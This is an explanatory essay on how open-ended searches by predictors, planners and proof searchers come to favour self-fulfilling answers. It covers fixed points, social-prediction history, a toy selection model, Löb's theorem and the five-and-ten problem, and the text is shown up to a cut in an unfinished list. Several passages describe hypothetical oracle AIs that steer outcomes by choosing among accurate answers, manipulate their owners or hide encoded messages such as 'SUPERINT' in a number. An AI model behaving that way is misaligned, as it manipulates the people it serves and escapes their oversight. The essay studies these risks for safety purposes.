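# When open-ended search over claims selects for answers that make themselves true

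## Open-ended questions, self-consistent answers and the three kinds of searcher

An open-ended query is a request for any answer that passes a given test, called the criterion. For example, someone asked to "name something surprising that will happen this month" can choose any event, as long as it is surprising and does happen. "Will this bank fail?" is not open-ended, because the questioner has already chosen the claim.

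Most open-ended queries are harmless. Someone who asks for a prime number above a million will accept any such number, and saying a number aloud does not make it prime. Problems arise when giving an answer can change whether it passes the query's test. Suppose someone asks a famous forecaster for a surprising prediction, and the forecaster answers "a run on this bank". Depositors hear of it and withdraw their savings, and the bank fails. The answer passes because it was surprising and came true, but the bank might have traded for years if the forecaster had named some other event. A search that checks only whether an answer passes treats such a claim the same as an ordinary claim, whose truth does not depend on anyone announcing it.

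Social scientists have argued for about a century over forecasts that change what they predict. The issue has recently come up in AI safety, where some researchers hope to avoid the dangers of goal-directed machines by building systems that only answer questions. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, points out that once somebody reads an answer and acts on it, the answer becomes one of the causes of the event it describes.

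Three kinds of program run searches of this sort, and each kind's answers affect the world in a different way. A predictor reports what will happen or how likely events are. It might be asked, for example, to "name something surprising that will happen this month." Its answers have their effect through the people who read them.

A planner searches for actions that it expects to achieve a goal, such as getting a parcel to Lisbon by Friday. Every candidate plan contains a forecast of the planner's own behaviour. For example, "I will hand the parcel to the nine o'clock courier" becomes true when the planner settles on it, and would probably have been false otherwise. This isn't a problem, because plans are meant to shape what the planner does.

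A proof searcher looks through formal proofs for one whose conclusion has a required form. Its typical query is "Find a proof that some action is best", and the program that runs the search then takes that action. Announcing a result does not change arithmetic, but the truth of a statement about what the program will do can depend on which proof the program finds. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, explains how such a proof can exist.

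Several answers often pass, so each searcher also needs a selection rule, such as returning the first answer found, the best-scoring one or a random one.

### The reaction function and its fixed points

The predictor is the easiest of the three to describe mathematically. Suppose the predictor announces that an event has probability p. After people respond, the event has probability f(p), which may differ from p, and f is called the reaction function. The announcement is accurate if f(p) = p, and such a p is called a fixed point of f, or a self-consistent answer. When nobody can influence the event, f is constant. For example, if the chance of rain is 0.3 whatever the forecaster announces, the only fixed point is 0.3, which is also what an ordinary meteorologist would forecast.

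Now suppose the event is a new restaurant surviving its first year, with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. Each ten percentage points of announced confidence bring in enough customers to add five points to its chances. The forecast is accurate only when p = 0.2 + 0.5p, which gives p = 0.4. If a forecaster announces 0.8, the restaurant's chance of surviving is 0.6, and if the forecaster announces 0.1, it is 0.25.

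Suppose instead that donors give to a fundraising drive only if it looks at least as likely to succeed as to fail, so that f(p) is 0.1 for every p below one half and 0.9 from one half up. Both 0.1 and 0.9 are then fixed points. A forecaster who announces either number will be right, and no further research into the donors can settle which to announce.

The third case is a traffic jam on a coast road. If the forecast probability of a jam is below one half, every driver takes the road and a jam is certain. If it is one half or more, every driver stays away and there is no jam. So f(p) is 1 when p is below one half and 0 otherwise, which means it has no fixed point and every forecast is wrong.

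Unlike the restaurant's function, the traffic jam's function has a break at one half. This matters because, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem in one dimension, a continuous function from the interval between 0 and 1 into the same interval has at least one fixed point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, retell a pencil-and-paper argument for the theorem. The function is drawn in a square, whose rising diagonal is the line on which the outcome equals the announcement. The pencil starts at f(0) on the left edge and ends at f(1) on the right edge. If it stays inside the square and never leaves the paper, it must touch the diagonal. In the traffic case, the pencil leaves the paper at one half and comes down on the other side of the diagonal.

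Continuity guarantees a fixed point but isn't necessary for one. The fundraising function also has a break, yet it has two fixed points. By a theorem of Knaster and Tarski, f has a fixed point even with breaks, as long as it never falls when p rises. Heitzig builds a proposal for safer predictors on this theorem.

A function has only one fixed point if it is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two announcements closer together by at least a fixed proportion. A theorem of Banach guarantees that a contraction of this interval has such a point, and that feeding each result back in as the next announcement leads to it. The restaurant function halves every distance, so starting from 0.8 gives 0.6, 0.5, 0.45 and so on down towards 0.4. Some functions that are not contractions also have a single fixed point. The only fixed point of f(p) = 1 − p is 0.5, though a forecaster who starts at 0.2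 and keeps correcting will alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever. In general, if the public reacts smoothly and always against the forecast, exactly one forecast is accurate. There can be several accurate forecasts only if the public goes along with the forecast strongly enough that the event's probability rises by as much as the announcement does between one fixed point and the next.

Heitzig gives an example with three self-consistent answers. A founder asks a predictor how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will read the reply. Announcing 0.1 makes her chance of success 0.1, announcing 0.9 makes it 0.9, and 0.8 also works, "but only precariously". The fundraising drive also has a precarious answer if we replace the break at one half with a steep ramp, along which f climbs from 0.1 at p = 0.45 to 0.9 at p = 0.55. The curve then crosses the diagonal at 0.5 as well, but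 0.5 is accurate only if the forecaster announces it exactly. A forecaster who aims for 0.5 and says 0.51 gets an outcome probability of 0.58, and one who then corrects to 0.58 gets 0.9.

Any number the predictor gives the founder settles something about her company, yet her question gives no basis for choosing that number over the others. Heitzig considers the existence of several self-consistent answers a greater difficulty than whether one exists at all, because a capable system could learn to influence outcomes through its rule for choosing among them. Having several such answers also means that a question about one given claim is not automatically safe. "Will this start-up succeed?" fixes the claim but still has three accurate answers. In an open-ended query, the searcher chooses the claim as well as the number.

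Accuracy scores raise the same issue. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, only the honest forecast scores best, as long as the forecast does not affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that when it does, a forecast is a fixed point exactly when it scores best against the outcomes it causes, with those outcomes held fixed. This does not settle which fixed point a predictor reaches, or what happens if it also takes its own effect on the outcome into account.

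### Can a public forecast be correct?

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in a 1928 thesis that economic theory and statistics alone could never make economic forecasting possible. He reasoned that a forecast published with enough authority sets off economic activity, which changes the outcome so that the forecast no longer fits. He held that this problem affects only predictions about society, not predictions about nature.

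Twenty years later, the sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite danger in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He tells a parable about the Last National Bank, which is flourishing in 1932 and has plenty of liquid assets. A rumour of insolvency spreads, depositors rush to withdraw their money, the queues frighten more depositors, and within days the bank is insolvent. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false account of a situation that provokes new behaviour, which then makes the account true. Predictions of the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, do not affect its orbit. Merton was troubled that such prophecies succeed, because the prophet can point to the ruined bank as proof of having been right all along. In a footnote, he names the counterpart, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that the prophecy fails, but he leaves it aside.

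Two papers published in 1954 answered the claim of impossibility. In one, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani separated private predictions, which change nothing because the forecaster keeps them quiet, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction could still come true. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) sets out their model. The market price p of a commodity depends on the price suppliers expect, which depends on the published forecast P, so p = R(P). R is a reaction function with prices in place of probabilities. If R is continuous and its values stay within bounds, then by Brouwer's theorem some forecast P* satisfies R(P*) = P*. A forecaster who knows how suppliers will respond can allow for the response and publish P*. In the other paper, Herbert Simon made the same argument about elections, where a published poll may draw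 voters to the leader (the bandwagon effect) or to the trailing candidate (the underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the serious obstacles to social prediction are those that private predictions already face.

This answers the claim that "it can't be done". It is less clear how much it helps a working forecaster, and later critics have questioned its assumptions about both continuity and knowledge. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Henshel, who argued in 1995 that continuous reaction functions misdescribe how societies behave, so the result hardly ever applies. The objection seems stronger for some audiences than for others. If a single regulator closes a bank whenever its forecast risk of failure passes one half, the reaction function jumps at that point. But the combined reaction of ten thousand drivers with different thresholds is close to a smooth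 curve.

Palacio-Vera objects that to find P* the forecaster has to know R, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast, and may never learn it. Smoothing the traffic example shows how much this can matter. If f falls linearly from 1 at p = 0.45 to 0 at p = 0.55, continuity restores an accurate forecast at 0.5, but a forecast of 0.51 leads to a jam with probability 0.4. Palacio-Vera also reports a 1964 extension by Rothschild in which farm prices adjust over time and the market never settles if suppliers even partly believe an imperfect public forecast.

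Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the question of whether a correct public prediction exists to a model of a whole exchange economy under uncertainty. In that model, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, continued to maintain that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases of self-defeating public prediction.

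In Palacio-Vera's own model, the effect of making a prediction public depends largely on who hears it. Each person chooses whether to cooperate and revises their expectations after each mistake. "Trackers" do what they expect most others to do, as in a bank run, while "hermits" do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a busy road. With enough hermits, a correct public prediction is possible whenever a correct private one is, and the forecaster need not know how widely people believe it. Among trackers alone, a correct public prediction is possible even when no correct private one is. In that case the outcome is not settled beforehand, but a public prediction that everybody believes settles it.

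The newest answer to Morgenstern does not assume continuity. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster who may randomise can always find valid predictions efficiently, even when the public's reaction is discontinuous. The method uses an algorithm that keeps its cumulative errors small on any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary. It runs this algorithm on n observed cases and combines the outputs into a single randomised predictor. For the best such algorithms, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

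"Valid" here means that the predictions pass a set of statistical tests fixed beforehand. Suppose the forecaster on the coast road tosses a coin each day to choose between announcing 0.49 and 0.50, and a jam occurs on every 0.49 day and on no 0.50 day. Over a year, jams occur on about half the days and the average forecast is 0.495, so a test that compares averages detects almost no error. A test that sorts the days by the exact announcement shows that the forecasts were badly wrong. Randomising helps the forecaster pass tests that are too coarse to separate neighbouring forecasts, but it doesn't make any single announcement more accurate.

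Perdomo warns against treating accuracy as the goal. A predictor can pass every bounded test and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. The same predictor can have a squared error at least as large as that of every rival in the comparison class, even when each rival is scored on the outcomes its own forecasts would have caused. For example, a forecast of 0.5 is perfectly accurate if announcing it gives the event a 50% chance, even though a different forecast might have made the event nearly certain.

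### Accurate, influential and self-fulfilling

Four properties are easy to confuse. A claim is self-referential if it mentions itself or the process that produces it. It is self-consistent if it is accurate once somebody has announced it. It is outcome-shaping if announcing it changes the outcome it describes, in either direction. And it is self-fulfilling if it comes true because somebody announced it or acted on it, and would probably have been false otherwise.

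| Claim | Self-referential | Self-consistent | Outcome-shaping | Self-fulfilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The sun will rise tomorrow" | no | yes | no | no |
| "The sun will rise tomorrow, whatever this forecast says" | yes | yes | no | no |
| "The coast road will be clear at noon", on the radio | no | no | yes | no |
| "The favourite will win", where the forecast lifts her chance from 0.90 to 0.95 | no | yes | yes | no |
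| "This bank will fail", said of a sound bank to believing depositors | no | yes | yes | yes |
| "Depositors will read this forecast and empty the bank", when they do | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The bank rumour shows that these claims can't always be spotted by their wording. It names a bank and an event but doesn't mention itself, so a filter that removed every self-referential answer would let it through. The election forecast shows that a claim can influence an outcome without being self-fulfilling. If the forecaster announces 0.95, the announcement is accurate and affects the result, but the favourite would probably have won without it.

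*Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) identifies four elements of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Some person or system treats the prediction as credible. Some person or system then employs it, by publishing it, acting on it or merely storing it for later use. The prediction concerns a system that is sensitive to this employment, and the predicted outcome comes about because of the employment's effect on that system. The paper's shortest definition is "a prediction with its outcome realized due to how it was employed". Publication isn't required, so a planner that acts on a forecast it never shows to anyone can still fulfil it.

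King and Mertens use a famous school experiment from 1968 as their standard example. Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson gave the pupils of a whole school an intelligence test and told the teachers that it had picked out the children about to "bloom". In fact they had chosen those children, about a fifth of the total, at random. Eight months later the chosen children had gained more IQ points than the rest. (Later reviewers caution against overstating the size of such effects.)

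King and Mertens distinguish three kinds of accurate prediction with an influence behind them. A transformative prophecy changes the outcome, as when a pupil succeeds only because a teacher expected it. In an operative prophecy, the teacher's expectation produces the success, but the pupil would otherwise have found some other motivation and succeeded anyway. A self-securing prophecy has no effect on the outcome. For example, the teacher would have marked a weak essay generously, but the essay is excellent, so the generosity never comes into play. King and Mertens count both transformative and operative prophecies as self-fulfilling. Merton's definition requires the prediction to be false at first, so it covers only the transformative kind, as does the narrower sense in the table. The narrow sense is the useful one for a search because it picks out the answers that pass only because the search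 returned them.

King and Mertens also show that whether a prediction fulfils or defeats itself can depend on the criterion used to judge it. For example, police software predicts that a district will have a high crime rate, and the department sends extra patrols. If the rate means recorded crime, the prediction comes true because the patrols record more of the crime that was already happening. If crime is measured independently of the patrols, the prediction may defeat itself because the patrols drive offenders elsewhere.

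Other writers define self-fulfilling prophecies differently. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, would exclude cases in which only the measurement or the perception changes. He also requires that at least some of the people involved mistake the cause, thinking that their belief reflected reality when it actually created that reality. British drivers keep left because they expect each other to, but they know why this works, so Biggs calls it a convention rather than a prophecy. This condition is sensible for a sociologist who studies error, but it matters less for a search, which can return a self-fulfilling claim whether or not anyone is confused about it. The forum LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* page is looser than either definition and counts any prophecy that makes itself more likely, so a forecast that raised a bank's risk of failure from 0.01 to 0.02 would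 qualify.

The narrow sense also requires the probability of the event if nobody announces anything, which the reaction function does not contain. In the fundraising drive example, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are both accurate. If the drive would have had a 0.1 chance of success without an announcement, the 0.9 forecast is self-fulfilling. If it would have had a 0.9 chance, the 0.1 forecast is self-fulfilling, and the 0.9 forecast only describes the chance the drive already had.

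## When a search returns self-fulfilling claims more often than ordinary ones

In an open-ended search, a self-fulfilling claim has an advantage over ordinary claims because returning it helps it pass. How much this matters depends largely on how hard it is for ordinary claims to pass. The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a predictor has to name something surprising that will happen this month, choosing from 10,000 candidate claims. Of these, 9,950 are ordinary claims about things like earthquakes, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming true regardless of what anyone announces. The other 50 are influenceable claims, about things like bank runs and petrol shortages, which can come true because they were announced. Each has a 60% chance of coming true if the predictor announces it and a 1 in 1,000 chance if it doesn't. For simplicity, assume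 the predictor can foresee which candidates would come true if it announced them.

About 10 ordinary claims and 30 influenceable ones would then pass. So about 75% of the passing answers are self-fulfilling, although influenceable claims make up only 0.5% of the pool. The general rule for the answers that pass is:

odds of self-fulfilling to ordinary = odds in the pool × ratio of their pass rates

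Here the odds in the pool are 50 to 9,950. Multiplying them by the ratio of pass rates, 0.6 to 0.001, or 600, gives odds of about 3 to 1. The table shows the average results for other numbers.

| Ordinary claims pass | Influenceable claims pass | Ordinary passes | Influenceable passes | Influenceable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 1,000 | 60% of the time | 9.95 | 30 | 75% |
| 1 time in 10,000 | 60% of the time | 1.0 | 30 | 97% |
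| half the time | 60% of the time | 4,975 | 30 | 0.6% |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 5% of the time | 9.95 | 2.5 | 20% |
| 1 time in 10,000 | 5% of the time | 1.0 | 2.5 | 72% |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 1 time in 1,000 (sealed answer) | 9.95 | 0.05 | 0.5% |

In the last row, nobody reads the answer until the month is over. The 50 influenceable claims then pass at the same rate as the others, so their share of the passing answers falls to their share of the pool.

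The requirement that answers be surprising is a large part of why the search favors self-fulfilling claims. If a predictor's probabilities are reliable, events that it rates at 1 in 1,000 happen about 1 time in 1,000. So the more surprising an answer has to be, the fewer ordinary claims can pass. A self-fulfilling claim avoids this trade-off because announcing it makes it more likely to come true. For example, a bank run can be very unlikely before someone announces that it will happen and quite likely afterward.

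The search also filters out self-defeating claims, such as the radio forecast of a clear coast road. Suppose the pool also held 50 such claims, each with a 50% chance of coming true if nobody heard it and no chance if people did. About 25 would pass a sealed search, but none would pass a public one. Anyone who studied only the answers from public searches would conclude that announcing a prediction always helps it come true.

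The audience can also select claims afterwards, so the predictor doesn't need foresight. If 10,000 forecasters each announced a different one of the original claims, about 40 would turn out to be right, and about 30 of those would have caused what they predicted. People who then listened only to the successful forecasters would mostly be listening to those 30.

### What has to be true for this to happen

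The high share of self-fulfilling answers depends on five conditions:

1. The answer reaches someone, or some system, that acts on it.
2. The test of the answer comes after that action, or the searcher allows for the action when it works out whether the answer will pass.
3. Ordinary claims rarely pass.
4. The pool contains claims that an announcement can make true.
5. The searcher can find those claims.

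King and Mertens count a prediction as self-fulfilling only if someone treats it as credible, but a search can return a claim that came true without anybody believing it. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, imagines a scholar who predicts how many papers will appear in a group of journals and publishes the prediction in one of them. The count would have been one short without the scholar's own paper. Harel excludes this case because nobody reacts to the prediction's content, but a search for accurate predictions would accept it.

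More often, though, an answer can make itself true only if people take it seriously. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) studies prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a public probability. Nechepurenko argues that these prices affect elections mainly through donors, party officials and journalists, and only rarely through ordinary voters, and that a price move has more influence if it lasts. After the American presidential debate of June 2024, the price of a Trump victory on the market Polymarket jumped by 11 points, but four hours later it was only 2 points above where it had started. A jump of the same size after the attempt on Trump's life in July was still there four hours later. Nechepurenko expects the July jump to have had far more social influence, but infers this from trading patterns and did not measure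 what donors did. The paper also cites earlier research that found the effects of public forecasts to be mixed and often overstated.

The second condition is about timing. In *The "Dartboard" Column*, Barber and Loeffler (1993) followed share prices after the *Wall Street Journal* printed analysts' recommendations in a monthly column. Over the next two days the shares gained an average of 4% more than would normally be expected, on about twice the usual trading volume. Part of the gain disappeared within 25 trading days. Publishing the answer to a search would therefore do more to make it true if the search was for "a share that will beat the market this week" than if it was for one that will beat it this year. Barber and Loeffler attributed the gain partly to naive buying and partly to real information in the recommendations, so not all of it was self-fulfilling.

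A claim can also be false when someone first makes it and become true later. Holovaty (2025), in *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, gives an example from Soundslice, a service that turns photographs of sheet music into something musicians can play back. ChatGPT was telling people they could use the site to hear guitar tablature typed out as plain text, which the site couldn't read. Holovaty's team noticed the strange uploads, traced them to ChatGPT and built the feature, which made the claim true. Nothing in the story suggests that ChatGPT was looking for claims that would come true, but a search that tested its answers after the launch could have returned this one.

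Whether the pool contains influenceable claims depends on what the audience can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It became a roadmap for the industry, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it. Chip makers had the engineers and the money to make the forecast come true, whereas no audience can make an earthquake happen.

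The model's 60% pass rate is high compared with what experiments have found so far. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, had 201 people play a game with two boxes for five rounds. The first box always held a dollar. The second held three dollars if an AI had "predicted" that the player would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The AI actually made the same prediction every round, "only the second box" for some players and "both boxes" for the others. Its overall accuracy still rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, because players facing the "both boxes" prediction increasingly took both. The effect was real but modest, and it worked through the contents of the boxes, since these players kept finding the second box empty when they took only that one.

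But weak influence can be enough if the criterion is hard to meet. In the table, influenceable claims that pass only 5% of the time still make up 72% of the passing answers when ordinary claims pass 1 time in 10,000. When ordinary claims pass half the time, even strong influence makes little difference. The share also depends on how many influenceable claims the predictor finds. If the predictor in the first row finds only 5 of the 50, their share drops from 75% to 23%.

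### How the selection rule changes the result

If the searcher picks at random among the answers that pass, the chance of picking a self-fulfilling one is the share of passing answers that are self-fulfilling, which is 75% in the first row. Picking at random stops the searcher from favouring one passing answer over another, but it doesn't remove the criterion's bias toward influenceable claims.

Returning the first passing answer gives the same 75% if the searcher goes through the pool in random order. Otherwise, the order can determine which kind of claim it returns. Suppose claims pass independently and the searcher checks all the ordinary ones first. The chance that none of the 9,950 passes is about 1 in 20,000, so the searcher almost never reaches the influenceable claims. If it checks the influenceable claims first, it will usually stop within two tries. A searcher might check those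 first without anyone intending it, for example if it starts with the topics people talk about most.

If the search returns the best-scoring claim, the result depends on what the score measures. Suppose the predictor has no foresight and returns whichever claim it thinks is most likely to come true once announced. If it gives every ordinary claim a probability of 0.001 and every influenceable one 0.6, it will always return an influenceable claim. Good evidence for a single ordinary claim changes this. If the predictor has seen seismograph readings that make one eruption 95% likely, it will announce the eruption, though the readings must be private or the eruption would no longer surprise anyone. A quantilizer picks at random from a top-ranked fraction of the options. If that fraction were a tenth of this pool, it would choose an influenceable claim only 5% of the time, but its answers would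 usually turn out false.

Scoring rules used to train a predictor can create further incentives, which depend on whether the predictor takes its own influence into account.

### The perverse donor

The model counts how often self-fulfilling answers come up, but not how much they change the world. In *Predicting perverse donors*, Armstrong (2019) argues that the accurate answer can be arbitrarily far from what would have happened without a prediction.

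A rich donor has written your charity a cheque for £1,000,000 but is willing to give any amount from £0 to £2,000,000. The donor asks you to predict the amount you will receive. If you predict £P, the donor replaces the cheque with one for £(P − 1). The only accurate prediction is £0, and if you make it, you get nothing. If a more generous donor instead writes £(P + 1), up to the maximum, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. A wider range makes the accurate prediction more extreme. The size of the original cheque doesn't matter, nor does whether the donor changes your prediction by a hundred pounds or a penny.

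Asking for less accuracy doesn't avoid this, because a looser test accepts more answers without favouring the ones close to what would have happened anyway. If a prediction only has to be within £1 of the donation, every amount from £0 to £2,000,000 passes. The average of these is £1,000,000, the amount on the original cheque, but Armstrong points out that this is a coincidence, since the cheque could have been for any other amount and the same predictions would have passed. A slight change in the donor's behaviour could also mean that only predictions in some other part of the range come within £1.

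A single pound has such a large effect because the donation rises by a pound for every pound in the prediction. The donor's reaction function therefore runs parallel to the diagonal, just below it, and meets it only at the end of the range. If the donor instead moved only halfway from the original £1,000,000 towards your prediction and then subtracted £1, the accurate prediction would be £999,998. If the donor moved 99% of the way, it would be £999,900. So the extreme result requires an audience that follows the prediction almost completely.

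Armstrong concedes that real donors are rarely like this. Donations usually result from a longer process involving several people, and the amount is roughly fixed. Self-confirming predictions do occur, notably in politics, but often the outcome was already close and the prediction only shifted it slightly. Armstrong makes an exception for questions like "Which share on this exchange is the most undervalued?", because people will trade on the answer. The *Wall Street Journal* column is a mild example of this.

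Predictions are more worrying when they give their reader a new idea. Armstrong imagines owning a million-dollar company that makes a hundred thousand dollars a year, and asking a clever AI for next year's expected profit. If the AI answers zero, the owner assumes it has foreseen some disaster and gives up, and the company folds. If it answers ten million, the owner looks for a project that could earn that much, finds one gamble, cancels everything else and puts all the money into it. With the extra funding, the gamble pays off. Both forecasts are accurate, but without them the company might have made its usual hundred thousand.

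In one strange example, the AI predicts a profit of £192,116,518,914.20. Split into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20, and with each number converted to its letter of the alphabet, this spells SUPERINT. The owner takes it as advice to build a superintelligence, which then produces exactly that profit. The AI can give this answer without wanting a superintelligence, because it need only find that the number would be accurate if announced. There are a hundred trillion possible fourteen-digit amounts, enough to encode a message, whereas a yes-or-no answer can encode very little. This is one reason for designs that restrict the list of possible answers.

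Armstrong thinks that whether a predictor would give such exotic answers depends on two things. The first is how self-confirming they are compared with ordinary answers. This is very hard to judge, because even a tiny mismatch between prediction and outcome at the ordinary answers can mean that the accurate answer is far from them, as with the donor. The second is whether the AI can explore unusual answers well enough to find the self-confirming ones. A simple system that continues sequences without a good model of the world probably can't.

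A commenter on the post objected that such a system could not produce this kind of influence because its training data contains no examples of it. Armstrong replied that it might learn gradually. Even routine forecasts change behaviour a little, so the system could learn which ones are most self-fulfilling and move on to more manipulative ones. This answers the objection only for a predictor that keeps learning from the results of its published forecasts. Without those results, a predictor would have to infer the effect from what it has learned about people in general.

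### Closed questions and settled facts

Neither the owner's question about profit nor the start-up founder's question in Heitzig's example was open-ended, but each had several accurate answers. Rubi and Johannes give two more examples in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. If a highly trusted predictor forecasts a rise in share prices, people buy and prices rise, while a forecast of a fall leads people to sell and prices fall. The other example is real prediction markets on whether a named person will find a romantic or research partner. A high probability makes the person look desirable and a low one suggests a hidden flaw, so either could affect who gets in touch.

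An open-ended query also lets the predictor choose its target. A predictor asked about one person's love life can only affect that person's prospects, unless the answer carries a hidden message. But if it is asked to "name a surprising couple who will get together this year", it can search millions of pairs for the two people most likely to act on the suggestion.

An open-ended query isn't enough to favor self-fulfilling claims. "Name a little-known ship that sank before 1900" accepts thousands of answers, but naming a ship today can't affect whether it sank then. Similarly, if someone asks for a town square with an undiscovered Roman bath beneath it, the answer may lead archaeologists to dig, but it can't affect whether a bath is there. An answer to "Name a square where archaeologists will find a Roman bath this year" can make itself true, because if there is a bath under the square, archaeologists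 may find it this year only because the answer led them to dig there.

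## Proof searchers that make a statement provable by acting on its proof

Open-ended queries are generally safe in mathematics, because proving a theorem about prime numbers can't change the primes. The exception is a statement about what a computer program will do, if that program will read the proof and act on it.

### Proofs about proofs

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic, which is used to reason about the natural numbers. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a computer can check it line by line. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true.

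Kurt Gödel found a way to express claims about a system's proofs inside the system itself. He gave every statement and every proof a code number, much as a computer stores a text as a string of zeros and ones. "X is provable" then becomes a claim about numbers, namely that some number codes a proof of X. Logicians write this as □X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives three facts about □ that hold in Peano Arithmetic, where the arrow means "if … then":

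- If the system proves A, it also proves □A.
- The system proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). In words, if "A implies B" and A are both provable, so is B.
- The system proves □A → □□A. In words, if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable.

The list doesn't include □A → A, which means "if A is provable, then A is true". If the system is sound, every statement of this form is true, but the system can't prove all of them. For example, let A be "0 = 1". Since A is false, □A → A means that A has no proof, or equivalently that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency.

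### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence H that is equivalent to "H is provable" is itself provable. H is true if it is provable and false if it isn't, so at first either answer seems possible, as with the result of the fundraising drive.

Martin Löb showed in 1955 that Henkin's sentence H is provable. He proved that if a system proves □X → X, it also proves X. H meets this condition because □H → H follows directly from what H means. The philosopher Graham Priest, in Inference (2021), calls the theorem surprising. A sound system can prove "if X is provable, then X" only when it can also prove X, although one would expect it to do so for every X.

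Löb's proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then X". Gödel's technique for building self-referential sentences guarantees that there is such an L for any X. In the version in Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem*, X is "I am Santa Claus". Assume that the system proves □X → X. It can then prove each of these lines in turn:

1. L ↔ (□L → X). This is how we chose L.
2. □L → □(□L → X). If L is provable, so is the statement equivalent to it.
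3. □L → (□□L → □X). This follows from line 2 by the second fact about □.
4. □L → □□L. This is the third fact about □.
5. □L → □X. This combines lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → X. This combines line 5 with the assumption that □X → X.
7. L. Line 6 is the statement to which L is equivalent.
8. □L. The system has just proved L, so by the first fact it also proves □L.
9. X. This follows from lines 6 and 8.

The argument uses the assumption only at line 6. Lines 1 to 5 hold for any X, including "I am Santa Claus", but a consistent system can't prove "if it is provable that I am Santa Claus, then I am Santa Claus" unless it already proves that I am. Priest points out that the same argument with "true" in place of "provable" is Curry's paradox, which seems to prove any statement because line 6 then relies on "if X is true, then X", which needs no special assumption. The standard response is to deny that this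 principle holds for every sentence.

For most statements, there is no way to prove □X → X without first proving X. But if a program will respond to a proof of X by making X true, anyone who reads its code can prove □X → X without knowing whether X is true. By Löb's theorem, X is then provable. The program acts on a proof much as depositors in a bank run act on a forecast, but somebody still has to make the forecast, whereas Löb's theorem guarantees that the proof exists.

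### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill and cares only about money. The agent is a program with access to its own source code and the code of the world around it. It spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". It takes the 5 if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and otherwise takes the 10. This looks sensible because nobody would expect a proof that the 5 is better.

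Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0". In formal logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. So if the agent takes the 5, every statement of the form "if it takes the 10, then B" is true, including the one in P. P is therefore true if the agent takes the 5, but false if it takes the 10, because it then gets 10 and not 0.

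Now suppose that P is provable. The agent will find a proof in which the 5 comes out ahead, so it will take the 5, and P will be true. All of this follows from the code, so the system can prove □P → P. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the 5. (Because the agent's search has a time limit, the full argument uses a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.)

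The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would get it nothing, which is true only because it takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking wouldn't help the agent, because the proof contains no mistake.

LessWrong's *Spurious Counterfactuals* page limits the term to evaluations that are too low. This makes sense because if the agent proved that taking the $5 would bring it $1,000 and then took it, it would get only $5. The statement would be false, so a sound system can't prove it. The agent never tests a statement about the bill it leaves behind. LessWrong's *5-and-10* page does include a version in which the evaluation is too high. The agent reasons that it will never take the $5, so "if I take the $5, I get a fortune" is true, and it takes the $5 for that reason, which makes its premise false. A sound proof searcher could not be misled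 in this way.

### A searcher that looks for one bad proof

Benja Fallenstein was the first to notice that spurious proofs were a problem for this kind of agent. Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, gave a worked example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). UDT is updateless decision theory, which recommends doing whatever one's earlier self would have committed to. In the example, one program finds proofs and another acts on them.

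At first, cousin_it tried giving the agent A a proof about what A would do when given that very proof. This can't work, because the proof would have to contain a statement that contains the whole proof. The solution is a third program, Q, which generates the proof. The proof can then refer to itself briefly as "the output of Q". The example has four parts:

- **U**, the world, pays 5 if A takes action 1 and 10 if A does anything else.
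- **A**, the agent, receives a proof from Q and checks it. If it is a valid proof that some action is best, A takes that action. Otherwise A makes the decision in its own way.
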